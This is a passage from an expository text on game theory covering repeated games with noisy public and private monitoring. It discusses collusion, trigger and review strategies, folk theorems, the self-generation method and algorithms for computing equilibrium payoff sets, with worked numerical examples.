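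At δ = 5/6, the players have to defect forever after the first bad signal. More patient players who did the same would get less, 1.53 at δ = 0.9 and only 1.09 at δ = 0.99, so they should shorten the punishment. For very patient players, about five rounds of mutual defection are enough. A bad signal arrives on average once in ten rounds of cooperation, so they cooperate in about ten rounds out of fifteen. Their average payoff is then about (10 × 2 + 5 × 1)/15 = 1.67, the same as at δ = 5/6.

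The loss equals 1/(q/p − 1), so it depends only on how many times more likely a bad signal is after a defection. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.31, q − p is still 0.3, but the loss is only about 0.03. If a defection no more than doubles the probability of a bad signal, the loss is at least 1, and the players might as well defect in every round.

### When the signal cannot identify the culprit

In this example, the players can't raise their average payoff above 1.67 by acting differently from each other. When both are supposed to cooperate, the same bad signal has to deter both from defecting, so both must lose from it. If only one cooperates, their payoffs in that round total 3, an average of 1.5, which is less than 1.67.

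Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found the same problem in a business partnership. Two partners choose how hard to work, and neither sees the other's effort. Their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Each partner receives 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus ka² for an effort of a.

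With k = 2.8, each partner gets about 0.27 in the one-round equilibrium and would get about 0.36 if both chose the efficient effort. In the repeated game, no equilibrium at any δ below 1 gives them more than 0.30 on average, and they can reach 0.30 only if δ is close enough to 1. If k is 3 or more, repetition does not raise the partners' average payoff.

Even when both partners choose the efficient effort, the project fails 29% of the time. To enforce that effort, they would have to punish each other after failures often enough to bring their payoffs down to about 0.07. They do better by working harder than is efficient. If each chooses an effort of 1/2, the project always succeeds, so a failure proves that somebody shirked. The threat to return to the one-round equilibrium forever then doesn't reduce their payoffs, because they never have to carry it out. Their payoffs are still lower than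 in the efficient outcome because of the extra effort.

Radner and colleagues explain why players lose so much payoff when effort is hidden on both sides. A player whose actions are hidden must get less than the target payoff after bad results and more after good ones, averaging out to the target. If both players' actions are hidden and the result reflects on both, both must get more than the target after a good result, which is possible only if the target lies well inside the feasible set. If only one player's actions are hidden, the other's payoff can fall when that player is rewarded and rise when that player is punished, so no payoff is lost.

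A signal that distinguishes one player's deviation from the other's allows similar transfers even when both players' actions are hidden, and the folk theorem for public monitoring relies on this. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) proves that partners who do not discount can also sustain efficient outcomes, although they see only the results. Two very patient players who do discount can get almost as much as players who do not under perfect monitoring, but they cannot in this partnership.

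### Why acting more often may not help

If players could react twice as quickly, a defector would gain only half as much before the others responded, but the others would have half as much time to collect evidence. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in 1991 that the net effect depends on the kind of news the players receive.

Suppose first that the bad signal in the running game is an accident, and accidents happen about four times as often when somebody defects. Over half a round, both probabilities are about half as large, so their ratio is still about four. The players can still get about 1.67 each.

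Suppose instead that the good signal is a success and the bad signal is the absence of one. Over a full round, the probability of no success is again 0.1 under cooperation and 0.4 after a defection. If successes arrive independently over time, these probabilities become √0.1 and √0.4 over half a round, or about 0.32 and 0.63. When the players move twice as often, a bad signal is therefore only twice as likely after a defection as under cooperation, and the best payoff in the formula falls to 1, which leaves no gain from cooperating.

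Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also found that players can benefit from getting their information late. Suppose an outsider collects the signals in the running example and announces them every second round, and the players punish only if both were bad. A single defection raises the probability of this from 0.01 to 0.04. That is still a fourfold increase, but the players now lose payoff to false alarms once every two rounds instead of every round. Their payoff rises to about 1.83, although they need a δ of about 0.98, because two bad signals in a row are rare and the punishment must therefore be heavier. This does not work if the players see each signal immediately, because after a good signal in the first round they could defect in the second without risking punishment.

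In 2007, Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that see a continuously fluctuating price and can adjust their output very often. They found that collusion becomes impossible as the time between adjustments shrinks.

Small changes are much harder to distinguish from random fluctuations over short periods. Suppose overproduction lowers the average price over a day by one standard deviation. If the firms punish the lowest 5% of daily prices, overproduction raises the probability of punishment from 5% to about 26%. If they move a hundred times a day, the effect on each observation is only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the probability rises from 5% to about 6%, so nearly all punishments are false alarms.

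Extremely low prices are better evidence of cheating, but if the firms punished only those, they would deter almost nobody, even if the punishment lasted forever. A price low enough that overproduction makes it even twice as likely occurs by chance only about once in 250 billion moves, so the firms would almost never carry out the punishment.

### How much patience makes up for how much noise?

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that applies to every Nash equilibrium with noisy signals, whether those signals are public or private:

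gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance)

All three quantities are averages over the course of the game, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. The gain is what a player gets per round by deviating in a given way. The variance measures how much the player's own payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. One takes the proportional change in each signal's probability, squares it and averages over the signals. For a defection against a cooperator in the running game, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, this is

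0.1 × (0.3/0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.3/0.9)² = 1.

The proof tracks the variation in payoffs that deters deviations. A player is deterred from deviating only if her continuation value varies with the signals, and it must vary more when the signals are less informative. Differences in promised payoffs must become differences in actual payoffs, and because of discounting this has to happen fairly soon. Large incentives therefore require actual payoffs to vary during the game.

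Under this limit, any noise makes cooperation in every round of the running game impossible. Payoffs would never vary, so nothing would deter a player from defecting to gain 1. If the players switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, they must defect in at least a share (1 − δ)/δ of the rounds. At δ = 0.9 this is one round in nine, so each player gets at most 1.89. The public equilibria calculated above reach only 1.67. The limit is higher because it also covers equilibria in which a mediator collects all the signals and tells the players what to do.

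Greater patience can therefore offset noisier signals, and the strength of incentives depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. If detectability falls by a factor of 100, 1 − δ must also fall by a factor of about 100 to keep incentives equally strong. When the ratio is very small, players behave almost as they would in a single round, even if δ is close to 1. This can happen in a large group that sees only one overall result, because each member has little effect on it.

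Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for public monitoring that holds when the ratio is large enough. They assume that each player's action produces its own independent signal and that no signal is extremely rare. The theorem covers nearly all feasible payoffs that give every player more than the stage equilibrium does.

The gap between the two results is wide. In one prisoner's dilemma with very frequent moves, where full cooperation gives each player 1, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least 2 for the players to get 0.9 each, but the proof guarantees this payoff only when the ratio is at least about 340. More frequent moves do not close the gap, because they reduce detectability and 1 − δ at the same rate and so leave the ratio about the same. The outcome then depends on details such as whether the signals are accidents or successes.

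### Punishing on statistical evidence

Players can also collect evidence for longer before they react. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) studies an employer who sees whether a worker succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The employer pays the efficient wage for a fixed number of periods and then reviews the results. If there were too few successes, both return to the one-round equilibrium for a while before a new review period begins.

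A longer review gives better evidence but delays the punishment. If δ is close enough to 1, the delay does little harm, and payoffs can be arbitrarily close to efficient. The problem of the two partners does not arise here because only the worker's actions are hidden. However, a worker who has done very well early on can coast until the next review, so the employer would like to hold it sooner. The worker deters this by threatening to return to the one-round equilibrium.

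*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies modern statistical tests to players who randomise. In its model, players see every action but not the probabilities behind them. For example, the bargain worth (1.1, 2.45) in the running game requires player 2 to defect in 45% of rounds. If she uses a private random draw to decide when, player 1 can see each defection but not the probability she is using.

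In one version, player 1 keeps a score for player 2 that starts at 1. After each round, he estimates the probability of her action from her earlier play, divides it by the probability they agreed on, and multiplies the score by the result. If the score reaches 40, both players defect forever. By Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, an honest player's score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If each player tests the other, the total risk of a false punishment is at most 5% over the infinite game. If player 2 defects every time, her score passes 40 after eight rounds. If she defects in 55% of rounds, detection takes about 300 rounds.

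With suitable thresholds, patient players can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least as much as an equilibrium of the stage game. But these strategies form only an approximate Nash equilibrium, so players may still gain slightly by deviating, and the result covers only deviations that use the same probabilities in every round. A player with a long honest record could start cheating and go undetected for some time, like Radner's coasting worker.

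A second version divides the game into blocks and tests each one separately, so a good record does not carry over to later blocks. This version covers every kind of deviation, and its strategies are approximately optimal after all but an unlikely set of histories. But it no longer protects players from false punishment. When players randomise, an honest player will eventually fail a test with probability 1 and be punished permanently. Capitaine and colleagues show that this happens late enough, on average, to leave payoffs close to the target.

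This guarantee applies only if the players are very patient. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the block-length formula gives about 1.1 million rounds, and δ must be within one hundred-millionth of 1.

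## How can the full set of equilibrium payoffs be calculated?

Trigger strategies, reviews and statistical tests show that players can sustain certain payoffs, but they do not rule out that another strategy does better. Nobody can check infinitely many strategies one by one. In the 1980s, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti found a way to search through payoffs instead. They first used it in their 1986 paper on cartels, then turned it into a general method in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

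### Promises instead of strategies

When strategies depend only on public signals, the players face the same infinite game tomorrow as they do today. Any perfect public equilibrium therefore splits into an action for each player today and a promised continuation value for each player after every possible signal. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) compares these promises with the rewards an employer offers to motivate a worker. But no court enforces the promises, so players can only promise payoffs that they would get in some equilibrium.

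Let W be a set of payoff combinations that the players may promise. Actions a and target payoffs v are enforceable on W if the players can choose a promise w(y) from W for every signal y such that two conditions hold:

- The payoffs add up, so that for each player i, vᵢ = (1 − δ)gᵢ(a) + δ × the expected value of wᵢ(y), where gᵢ(a) is the player's payoff today.
- No player can get more than vᵢ by choosing a different action today, given the promises.

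The operator B maps W to B(W), the set of all target payoffs that some actions can deliver in this way. W is self-generating if it lies inside B(W), so the players can deliver every payoff in W using only promised payoffs from W.

Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set W is an equilibrium payoff. For any v in W, some actions and promises yield v. The players take those actions today, and when the signal arrives, the promise attached to it becomes the new target. That target is also in W, so further actions and promises yield it, and so on forever. This defines what the players do after every history. Nobody gains from a single deviation at any point, so by the one-shot deviation principle the strategies are an equilibrium. They yield v because after n rounds the part of v that is still only a promise has weight δⁿ, which goes to zero.

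The last step works only if W is bounded. If players could promise any number, two cooperating players with δ = 1/2 could claim an average of 10 each by promising an average of 18 from the next round on, then 34 from the round after that, and so on. Each claimed average would equal half the current payoff of 2 plus half the next promise, but the players would receive only 2 in every round.

The set of all equilibrium payoffs, E, is self-generating, because every equilibrium can be split into current actions and promised future payoffs that also lie in E. Every self-generating set is contained in E, so E is the largest one, and it satisfies E = B(E).

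Levin's first example is the running game with every payoff reduced by 1. With the original payoffs, the set containing only (1, 1) and (2, 2) is self-generating for δ ≥ 1/2. The players achieve (1, 1) by both defecting and promising (1, 1) again whatever happens. They achieve (2, 2) by both cooperating and promising (2, 2) if both cooperated and (1, 1) otherwise. Following these promises round by round amounts to playing grim trigger.

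### Running the calculation by hand

Enlarging the set of possible promises never shrinks the set of payoffs that can be delivered. So one can start with a set known to contain E and apply B repeatedly. Each step removes payoffs that would require promises outside the current set but never removes an equilibrium payoff, and the sets converge to E.

Suppose that in the running game both players always choose the same action, see all past actions and can use a shared random draw. Their payoffs are equal, so each set is an interval from a lowest value l to a highest value h. The payoffs in the table run from 0 to 3, so the calculation can start with the interval [0, 3].

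A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 today. To deter this, the players must promise a cooperator at least (1 − δ)/δ more than a defector. The worst they can promise a defector is l, so mutual cooperation is possible only if h − l is at least this large. Mutual defection needs no such reward. One step of the calculation therefore gives

new l = (1 − δ) + δl

new h = 2(1 − δ) + δh if h − l ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, and (1 − δ) + δh otherwise.

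The random draw fills in everything between the two ends.

| Step | δ = 0.6 (required gap 0.67) | δ = 0.4 (required gap 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 0.40 to 2.60 | 0.60 to 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 to 2.36 | 0.84 to 2.16 |
| 3 | 0.78 to 2.22 | 0.94 to 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.87 to 2.13 | 0.97 to 1.19 |
| Limit | 1 to 2 | 1 |

At δ = 0.6 the interval never becomes narrower than 1, so cooperation remains possible. At δ = 0.4 the interval is 1.32 wide after two steps, so the players can no longer promise a cooperator 1.5 more than a defector. From then on they can only defect, and the set shrinks to the single payoff 1.

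One can read the interval after n steps as the payoffs the players could reach if an outsider honoured any promised payoff between 0 and 3 at the end of n rounds. At δ = 0.4, these promises support cooperation for at most two rounds.

As long as cooperation remains possible, the width of the interval approaches 1. Cooperation therefore remains possible in the limit if (1 − δ)/δ ≤ 1, which is equivalent to δ ≥ 1/2. This is the same threshold as for grim trigger.

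The method also covers noisy signals. In the example where false alarms reduced the best symmetric payoff to 1.67, the interval runs from 1 to 1.67 once δ is at least 5/6. At δ = 0.9, the players can achieve 1.67 by defecting forever with probability 5/9 after a bad signal and otherwise continuing to cooperate. Their continuation payoff is then always 1 or 1.67, the two ends of the interval. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti call this a "bang-bang" property, and it greatly reduces the number of equilibria one has to consider. They also show that, under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must have this form after every history.

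### Signals that show who deviated

A shared bad signal wastes payoff because both players must lose from it. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which very patient players can avoid almost all of this waste. Levin's statement of the theorem assumes full dimensionality and two rank conditions on the signals. Then, for any closed set of payoffs in the interior of the feasible and individually rational region, there is a threshold below 1 such that every payoff in the set is a perfect public equilibrium payoff whenever δ is above the threshold.

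The first condition, individual full rank, applies to each player separately. Each of a player's actions produces a probability distribution over signals, and these distributions must be linearly independent whatever the other players do. So no action can produce the same distribution as another of the player's actions or a random mixture of the others.

Pairwise full rank is a condition on two players. It requires at least one combination of actions at which the signal distributions that each player can produce by changing only his own action have exactly one linear dependency between them. That dependency is unavoidable because the distribution with no deviation is counted once for each player. When the condition holds, one player's deviation cannot be mistaken for the other's.

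The running game meets both conditions if the bad signal comes in two versions, one pointing to each player:

| | Good | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| **Both defect** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

None of the first three rows is a combination of the other two, so pairwise full rank holds when both cooperate. If the players could not tell the two suspect signals apart, their columns would merge and the second and third rows would both become (0.6, 0.4), as in the earlier example. The condition would then fail.

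With separate signals, the players can move continuation value from the suspect to the other player. After "suspect 1", player 1's continuation value falls by T and player 2's rises by T, and the reverse happens after "suspect 2". A defection by player 1 makes "suspect 1" more likely by 0.3 and leaves "suspect 2" unchanged, so he is deterred if

0.3δT ≥ 1 − δ.

At δ = 0.99, a transfer T of about 0.034 is enough. If both players cooperate, each is as likely to receive the transfer as to give it, so on average neither gains nor loses. A shared punishment would have to be just as large, but both players would lose that amount after every false alarm.

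The target payoffs must lie far enough inside the feasible set to leave room for the transfers. Starting from (2, 2), the players cannot raise one payoff by as much as they lower the other, because along the edge of the set player 2 gains only 1 for every 2 that player 1 gives up. If they aim for (1.9, 1.9), they can make transfers of up to about 0.3. More patient players need smaller transfers, so they can aim closer to (2, 2). They still cannot reach it exactly, because payoffs that never vary cannot deter defection.

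A market price can satisfy pairwise full rank even though it depends only on total output. Suppose each of two firms can produce one unit or two, and firm 1 produces one while firm 2 produces two. Firm 1 can deviate only by raising the total from three to four, and firm 2 only by lowering it to two. If at least three price levels are possible and each total gives a sufficiently different distribution of prices, these deviations can be distinguished statistically. They can't be distinguished when both firms produce one unit, because either firm's deviation raises the total to three. But the condition can still hold close to that outcome if the firms randomise slightly. Levin therefore attributes the costly price wars in Green and Porter's cartel to the restriction to symmetric strategies. The condition fails in the partnership that Radner, Myerson and Maskin studied because the only two signals,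 success and failure, are too few.

### The payoffs of very patient players

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1994 that the limit of the equilibrium set as δ approaches 1 can be found without iterating. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) describes and extends the method.

The calculation starts by assigning a weight to each player's payoff. With two players, weights of 1 and 1 give the sum of the payoffs, while weights of −1 and 0 are used to find player 1's lowest payoff. The next step is to find the highest weighted total that any actions can deliver when no promised future payoffs may have a higher weighted total than the target payoffs themselves. For given actions, this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The maximum over all actions is an upper limit on the weighted total of equilibrium payoffs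 at every δ, because the promises made in the best equilibrium are themselves equilibrium payoffs.

Each choice of weights rules out all payoffs on one side of a line, or of a plane with three players, and leaves a half-space. The limit set is the intersection of all these half-spaces, provided that the intersection has as many dimensions as there are players.

In the noisy version of the running game with one shared bad signal, equal weights and pure actions give a maximum total of about 3.33, or the same 1.67 each as before. With a separate signal for each suspect, transfers between the players leave the total unchanged, so the maximum is 4. Weights of −1 and 0 give player 1's minmax payoff of 1. Together, all possible weights then leave exactly the four-sided region that patient players could sustain under perfect monitoring.

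The discount factor does not affect these calculations. If δ rises, the players can move every promised payoff part of the way towards the target payoff without changing anyone's incentives or the target. For example, to offset a gain of 1 they need a difference in promised payoffs of 1/9 at δ = 0.9 but only 1/99 at δ = 0.99. The new promised payoffs lie between the old ones and the target, so they stay inside any convex set that contained both. A convex set of equilibrium payoffs therefore never shrinks as the players become more patient.

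The original method fails when the surviving set has too few dimensions. In that case, Fudenberg and colleagues repeat the calculation, allowing only promised payoffs within the smallest line or plane that contains this set. Each repetition lowers the dimension, so the procedure must stop. In the three-player matching game, the first pass leaves every payoff from 0 to 1 that is the same for all three players. The second pass allows only equal promised payoffs and raises the lower end to 1/4, the limit that Fudenberg and Maskin found by a special argument.

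The extension also corrects Wen's effective minmax for the case where players cannot observe mixing probabilities. In one example, players 1 and 2 always receive the same payoff and player 3 receives its negative. Wen's value for player 1 is 2.5, which requires player 3 to choose between two actions with equal probability. If the others see only the action player 3 takes, promised future payoffs must make player 3 indifferent between the two. Because player 1's payoff is the opposite of player 3's, this makes player 1 indifferent too, and the lowest payoff the others can impose on player 1 rises to 3.

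For symmetric strategies, the calculation allows only promises that give both players the same amount. Under this restriction, separate suspect signals don't help in the running game with pure actions, and the best payoff is again 1.67. Fudenberg and colleagues also use the method to find cases in which players can reach an efficient payoff exactly. The efficient frontier must have a flat part along which players can shift enough value to deter deviations, so that every promise is efficient too.

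Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, extend the method to stochastic games, in which the stage game can change depending on what the players do. Their extension applies when the limit set does not depend on where the game starts. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, in *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set*, show that with pure strategies the limit set has finitely many corners and flat sides. With mixed strategies it can have a more complicated shape, even in a repeated game with two players.

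### Computing the set for a given discount factor

When players are only moderately patient, the half-space method gives only an upper limit on the set of equilibrium payoffs, so calculating the set requires applying the operator B numerically. In *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003) do this for games with perfect monitoring and public randomisation. They approximate each set by straight boundaries in a fixed number of directions. Their algorithm produces one set that contains all equilibrium payoffs, a second that contains only equilibrium payoffs, and strategies that support these payoffs.

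The second set guards against stopping the iteration too early. At δ = 0.499, just below the threshold in the running game, the symmetric interval at first approaches the interval from 1 to 2, as if cooperation were possible. Its width falls below the required 1.004 only after nine steps, and the interval then begins to collapse. A program that stops once the ends move by less than 0.01 would stop after seven steps and wrongly report that the players can cooperate.

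Judd and colleagues check the result by shrinking the final set slightly and testing whether the smaller set is self-generating. Here the interval from 1.01 to 1.99 fails the test because it is too narrow to support cooperation. At δ = 0.6 the same interval passes, which proves that every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff.

*An Algorithm for Two-Player Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2012) gives a much faster method for two players who use pure strategies and public randomisation. The method tracks only the corners of the payoff set. At each corner, either the players repeat the same actions forever, or at least one of them is indifferent between following the plan and deviating today. The set therefore has at most three times as many corners as there are action combinations.

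In the running game, the equilibrium payoff set has only four corners, although the limit is twelve. The players reach (1, 1) by defecting every round and (2, 2) by cooperating every round. To reach (2.5, 1) at δ = 0.6, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the first round. Before each later round, a random draw determines whether they start cooperating permanently, with probability 2/3, or repeat the unequal round. Any deviation leads to permanent defection. Player 2 is exactly indifferent between cooperating in the unequal round and defecting. The same construction, with different probabilities, works for every δ of at least 1/2. The full set is therefore the whole four-sided region when δ is at least 1/2, and only (1, 1) when δ is lower.

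Other games change more gradually. Abreu and Sannikov work through a duopoly with three output levels. Judging by the payoff table, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 in a single round, although the paper gives the figure as 1. At δ = 0.4, player 1's lowest equilibrium payoff is about 0.43. The algorithm also shows how each corner of the equilibrium payoff set depends on the others, which often allows an exact solution. Economists can then calculate how a change in costs or demand would move the corners.

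Abreu and Sannikov compared the two algorithms on a duopoly with fifteen output levels per firm. Their algorithm took 0.34 seconds, and a version of the older one took 6 minutes 51 seconds. They caution that the comparison is rough because the programs were written in different languages.

They also found a game in which the older check fails although the set is correct. The game's equilibrium payoffs form a narrow triangle, and a slightly smaller triangle is not self-generating. They instead apply B to the smaller set several times and combine the results. If the combined set contains the original smaller set, all its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs.

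With three or more players, the set can be much harder to describe. The supplement to *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) contains a three-player repeated game whose equilibrium set has infinitely many corners. Judd and colleagues' approach still applies in principle, because it fixes the number of directions in advance, but the amount of computation grows quickly. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* extends their inner and outer approximations to games whose circumstances change over time. Coleman and Sargent have published open code for the outer approximation, with a repeated prisoner's dilemma as the example.

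All these methods require players to agree on which continuation payoffs they have been promised. With private signals they may not agree, and a player's best action depends on what she thinks the others have seen. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) point out that no comparably simple description of the equilibrium set is available under private monitoring for a fixed δ.

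## Can players cooperate when each sees only a private signal?

The standard example of private monitoring, which George Stigler described in 1964, is a group of rival firms that can cut prices secretly. Each firm sees its own sales, but not the others' prices or sales, so the firms have no public record on which to base a punishment.

In the running game, suppose each player sees a good or bad signal about the other's action after every round. Each signal is wrong 5% of the time, and the two players' errors are independent. The payoffs in the table are averages and give the players no information beyond their signals.

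### Why grim trigger fails

Suppose both players use grim trigger and player 1 sees a bad signal after the first round. He knows that player 2 cooperated, because grim trigger starts with cooperation, so the signal must be wrong. She has probably seen a good signal about him, so he believes with probability 0.95 that she is still cooperating. At δ = 0.9, he averages about 1.20 if he defects forever, as grim trigger requires, and about 1.52 if he ignores the signal and keeps cooperating until the next bad signal, so he does not punish her. But if nobody punishes after a bad signal in the first round, players can defect in that round without penalty, and cooperation breaks down.

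In Green and Porter's cartel, each firm joins a price war because it expects the others to do the same, but here player 1 would be starting one alone. His strategy after a bad signal (defect forever) and player 2's after a good one (grim trigger) are not best responses to each other, so the game after round one can't be treated as a copy of the original with new promises. By round ten, he would have to weigh 512 sequences of signals that she might have seen.

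The problem is much smaller if the players' signals tend to be wrong at the same time. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) derives how strong the correlation has to be. If each signal is still wrong 5% of the time, but 90% of one player's errors coincide with an error by the other, then after a bad signal player 1 puts a probability of only 0.1 on player 2 still cooperating. Grim trigger then works at δ = 0.9. Mailath and Morris (2006) study signals that are almost public in this sense, and ask when equilibria designed for public signals survive. Those that require players to remember only a limited number of past rounds do survive if the signals are close enough to public.

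### Starting with some doubt

With independent errors, a bad signal in round one is uninformative because player 1 is certain that player 2 cooperated. Tadashi Sekiguchi removed that certainty in a 1997 paper by having each player randomise once, at the start, between grim trigger and permanent defection.

At δ = 0.59, each player chooses grim trigger with probability 0.88. Both strategies then give an average payoff of about 1.74, so the players are willing to randomise. From then on, a player prefers to cooperate if he believes the probability that the other is still cooperating is above 0.88, and to defect if he believes it is lower.

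A player who cooperates and sees a good signal raises his estimate of the probability that the other player is cooperating from 0.88 to 0.94. After a bad signal he lowers it to 0.26, because the other player may have been defecting from the start. A long run of good signals never raises the estimate above about 0.95, since the other player may have just seen a false bad signal. One bad signal after such a run lowers it to 0.46 or less, so he always punishes a bad signal.

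Oddly, the method fails when players are more patient. At δ = 0.9, they would be indifferent at the start only if each chose grim trigger with probability 0.23. After a long run of good signals, a bad one would leave the estimate at 0.46, so a player would rather keep cooperating than punish.

Patient players can overcome this problem by splitting the game into five separate games, a method Bhaskar and Obara take from Glenn Ellison. Rounds 1, 6, 11 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 7, 12 and so on form another, and players ignore the history of one game when playing another. Within each game, the next round is five periods away, so it has a weight of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The players again get about 1.74.

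Sekiguchi proved that players can come close to full cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas as errors become rare. Bhaskar and Obara extended this to every prisoner's dilemma and to more than two players. They also used a stricter solution concept, sequential equilibrium, in which players must respond optimally to their beliefs after every private history. Obara had already shown in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (1999) that the same mixture works for large groups.

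### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione, followed by Ely and Välimäki in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), found equilibria in which a player does not need to know what the other has seen, because his strategy is optimal whatever the other has seen. Such equilibria are called belief-free.

*A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) explains the idea with the same payoffs as the running game. At δ = 0.9 and with 5% errors, each player follows a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and after every good signal. After a bad signal, the player cooperates with probability 0.383 and otherwise defects.

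Consider player 2's choice in any round. Defecting gains her 1, whatever player 1 is doing. It also raises the probability that he sees a bad signal from 0.05 to 0.95, and he defects after a bad signal with probability 0.617. If he does defect, she loses 2 in the next round, whether she is cooperating then (0 instead of 2) or defecting (1 instead of 3). The expected loss, discounted by one round, is

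0.9 × 0.9 × 0.617 × 2 ≈ 1,

which cancels the gain. She is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, even if she could look at player 1's signals. Any strategy is a best response, including the one she is supposed to follow, and the same is true for him.

Because she is indifferent, her payoff can be calculated as if she always cooperated. She gets 2 in the first round. Later, player 1 defects only when he has seen a false bad signal and decides to punish it, which happens in about 3% of rounds, so she averages 1.938 from round two on. Altogether she gets

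0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.938 ≈ 1.944.

*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) gives a general formula for this value, which is 2 − 0.05/0.9 in the running game. The earlier formula gives the same value for a public signal that is bad 5% of the time under cooperation and 95% of the time after a defection. So the players lose no more to false alarms than they would with that public signal, although they never agree on when a punishment is due. The strategy works for any δ of at least about 0.556, but the probability of forgiveness has to be adjusted to δ. At δ = 0.95, it would be 0.415.

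Players can also approach unequal payoffs such as (2.5, 1) by letting player 1 defect without consequences in slightly fewer than half of the rounds. His behaviour in the remaining rounds has to keep player 2 indifferent in every round. If he could defect freely in exactly half, the required punishment probabilities would add up to more than 1, so Olszewski gives him m free rounds out of every 2m + 1. As m grows and the signals become more accurate, very patient players can get as close to (2.5, 1) as they like. This is how Ely and Välimäki obtain the whole folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with nearly accurate signals.

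*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) shows that a version of the self-generation method works again for belief-free equilibria. The payoff a player can still earn depends only on the other player's private history, so this history can replace the public record. Satoru Takahashi later used belief-free strategies for players who meet a new partner in every round.

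In most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, however, belief-free equilibria cannot reach all feasible and individually rational payoffs, even when the noise becomes negligible. The game of mild and harsh actions is an extreme case. A player who is harsh loses at least 1 in that round, so he must expect to be compensated later, whatever the other has seen. She can compensate him by at most 1 per round, by being mild when she would otherwise have been harsh. But she must also be willing to carry out that harshness, so he would have to compensate her in turn. Because of discounting, the compensation required grows at every step. Under Olszewski's upper bound, the only possible belief-free payoff is (1, 1), from permanent mildness, whereas under perfect monitoring patient players could also sustain averages as low as 0.1 each.

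### Longer reviews

If signals are much less accurate, players can collect more of them before reacting. Matsushima's 2004 folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent errors uses this method and holds however inaccurate the signals are. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains the method with a year-long review. If a good signal arrives with probability 0.6 on a day of cooperation and 0.3 on a day of defection, a year of cooperation produces about 219 good signals and a year of defection about 110, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce.

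Because the signals are independent, the player under review learns nothing about her score and has no reason to change her behaviour during the year. If she could infer from her own signals that the other player had already seen 250 good days, she could defect for the rest of the year without risk, like Radner's coasting worker. Yuichi Yamamoto's *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* extended the folk theorem to prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players, and showed that the result still holds when signals are slightly correlated.

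Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem in 2006 for games other than the prisoner's dilemma under nearly perfect monitoring. They divide play into blocks. In each block, every player chooses between two strategies, one that gives the next player a high payoff and one that gives a low payoff. At the start of a block, each player is indifferent between the two, whatever the others have seen, but within the block players act on their beliefs about the others' signals. They can coordinate because everyone is almost sure that the others saw what actually happened.

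Takuo Sugaya combined the two ideas by replacing each round of such a block with a long review. But during a review, a player gradually learns what the other is doing, which may change his own best action. In the 2012 paper, players therefore announce their next action before each review. If a player announces an action that is wrong given what the other has seen, she adjusts her strategy so that carrying it out is still best for him. She also punishes him for the error, so he has a reason to announce his best guess.

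Sugaya (2022) then showed, in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, how players can send these messages through their actions. The paper proves the folk theorem for two-player games without separate messages or a shared random draw. The signals need not be accurate, independent or almost public. The theorem holds generically (in all but exceptional cases), provided each player can see enough different signals.

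This is the most general of these results, but it is of little use when players are only moderately patient. Iwasaki and colleagues call its strategies "excessively complicated" and note that they require nearly complete patience. The 0.383 strategy needs only one round of memory and a δ of 0.556.

In the 2012 paper, Sugaya attributes the lost payoff in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership to strategies that depend only on the public results. Partners might do better if they also considered their own past effort.

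### What communication adds

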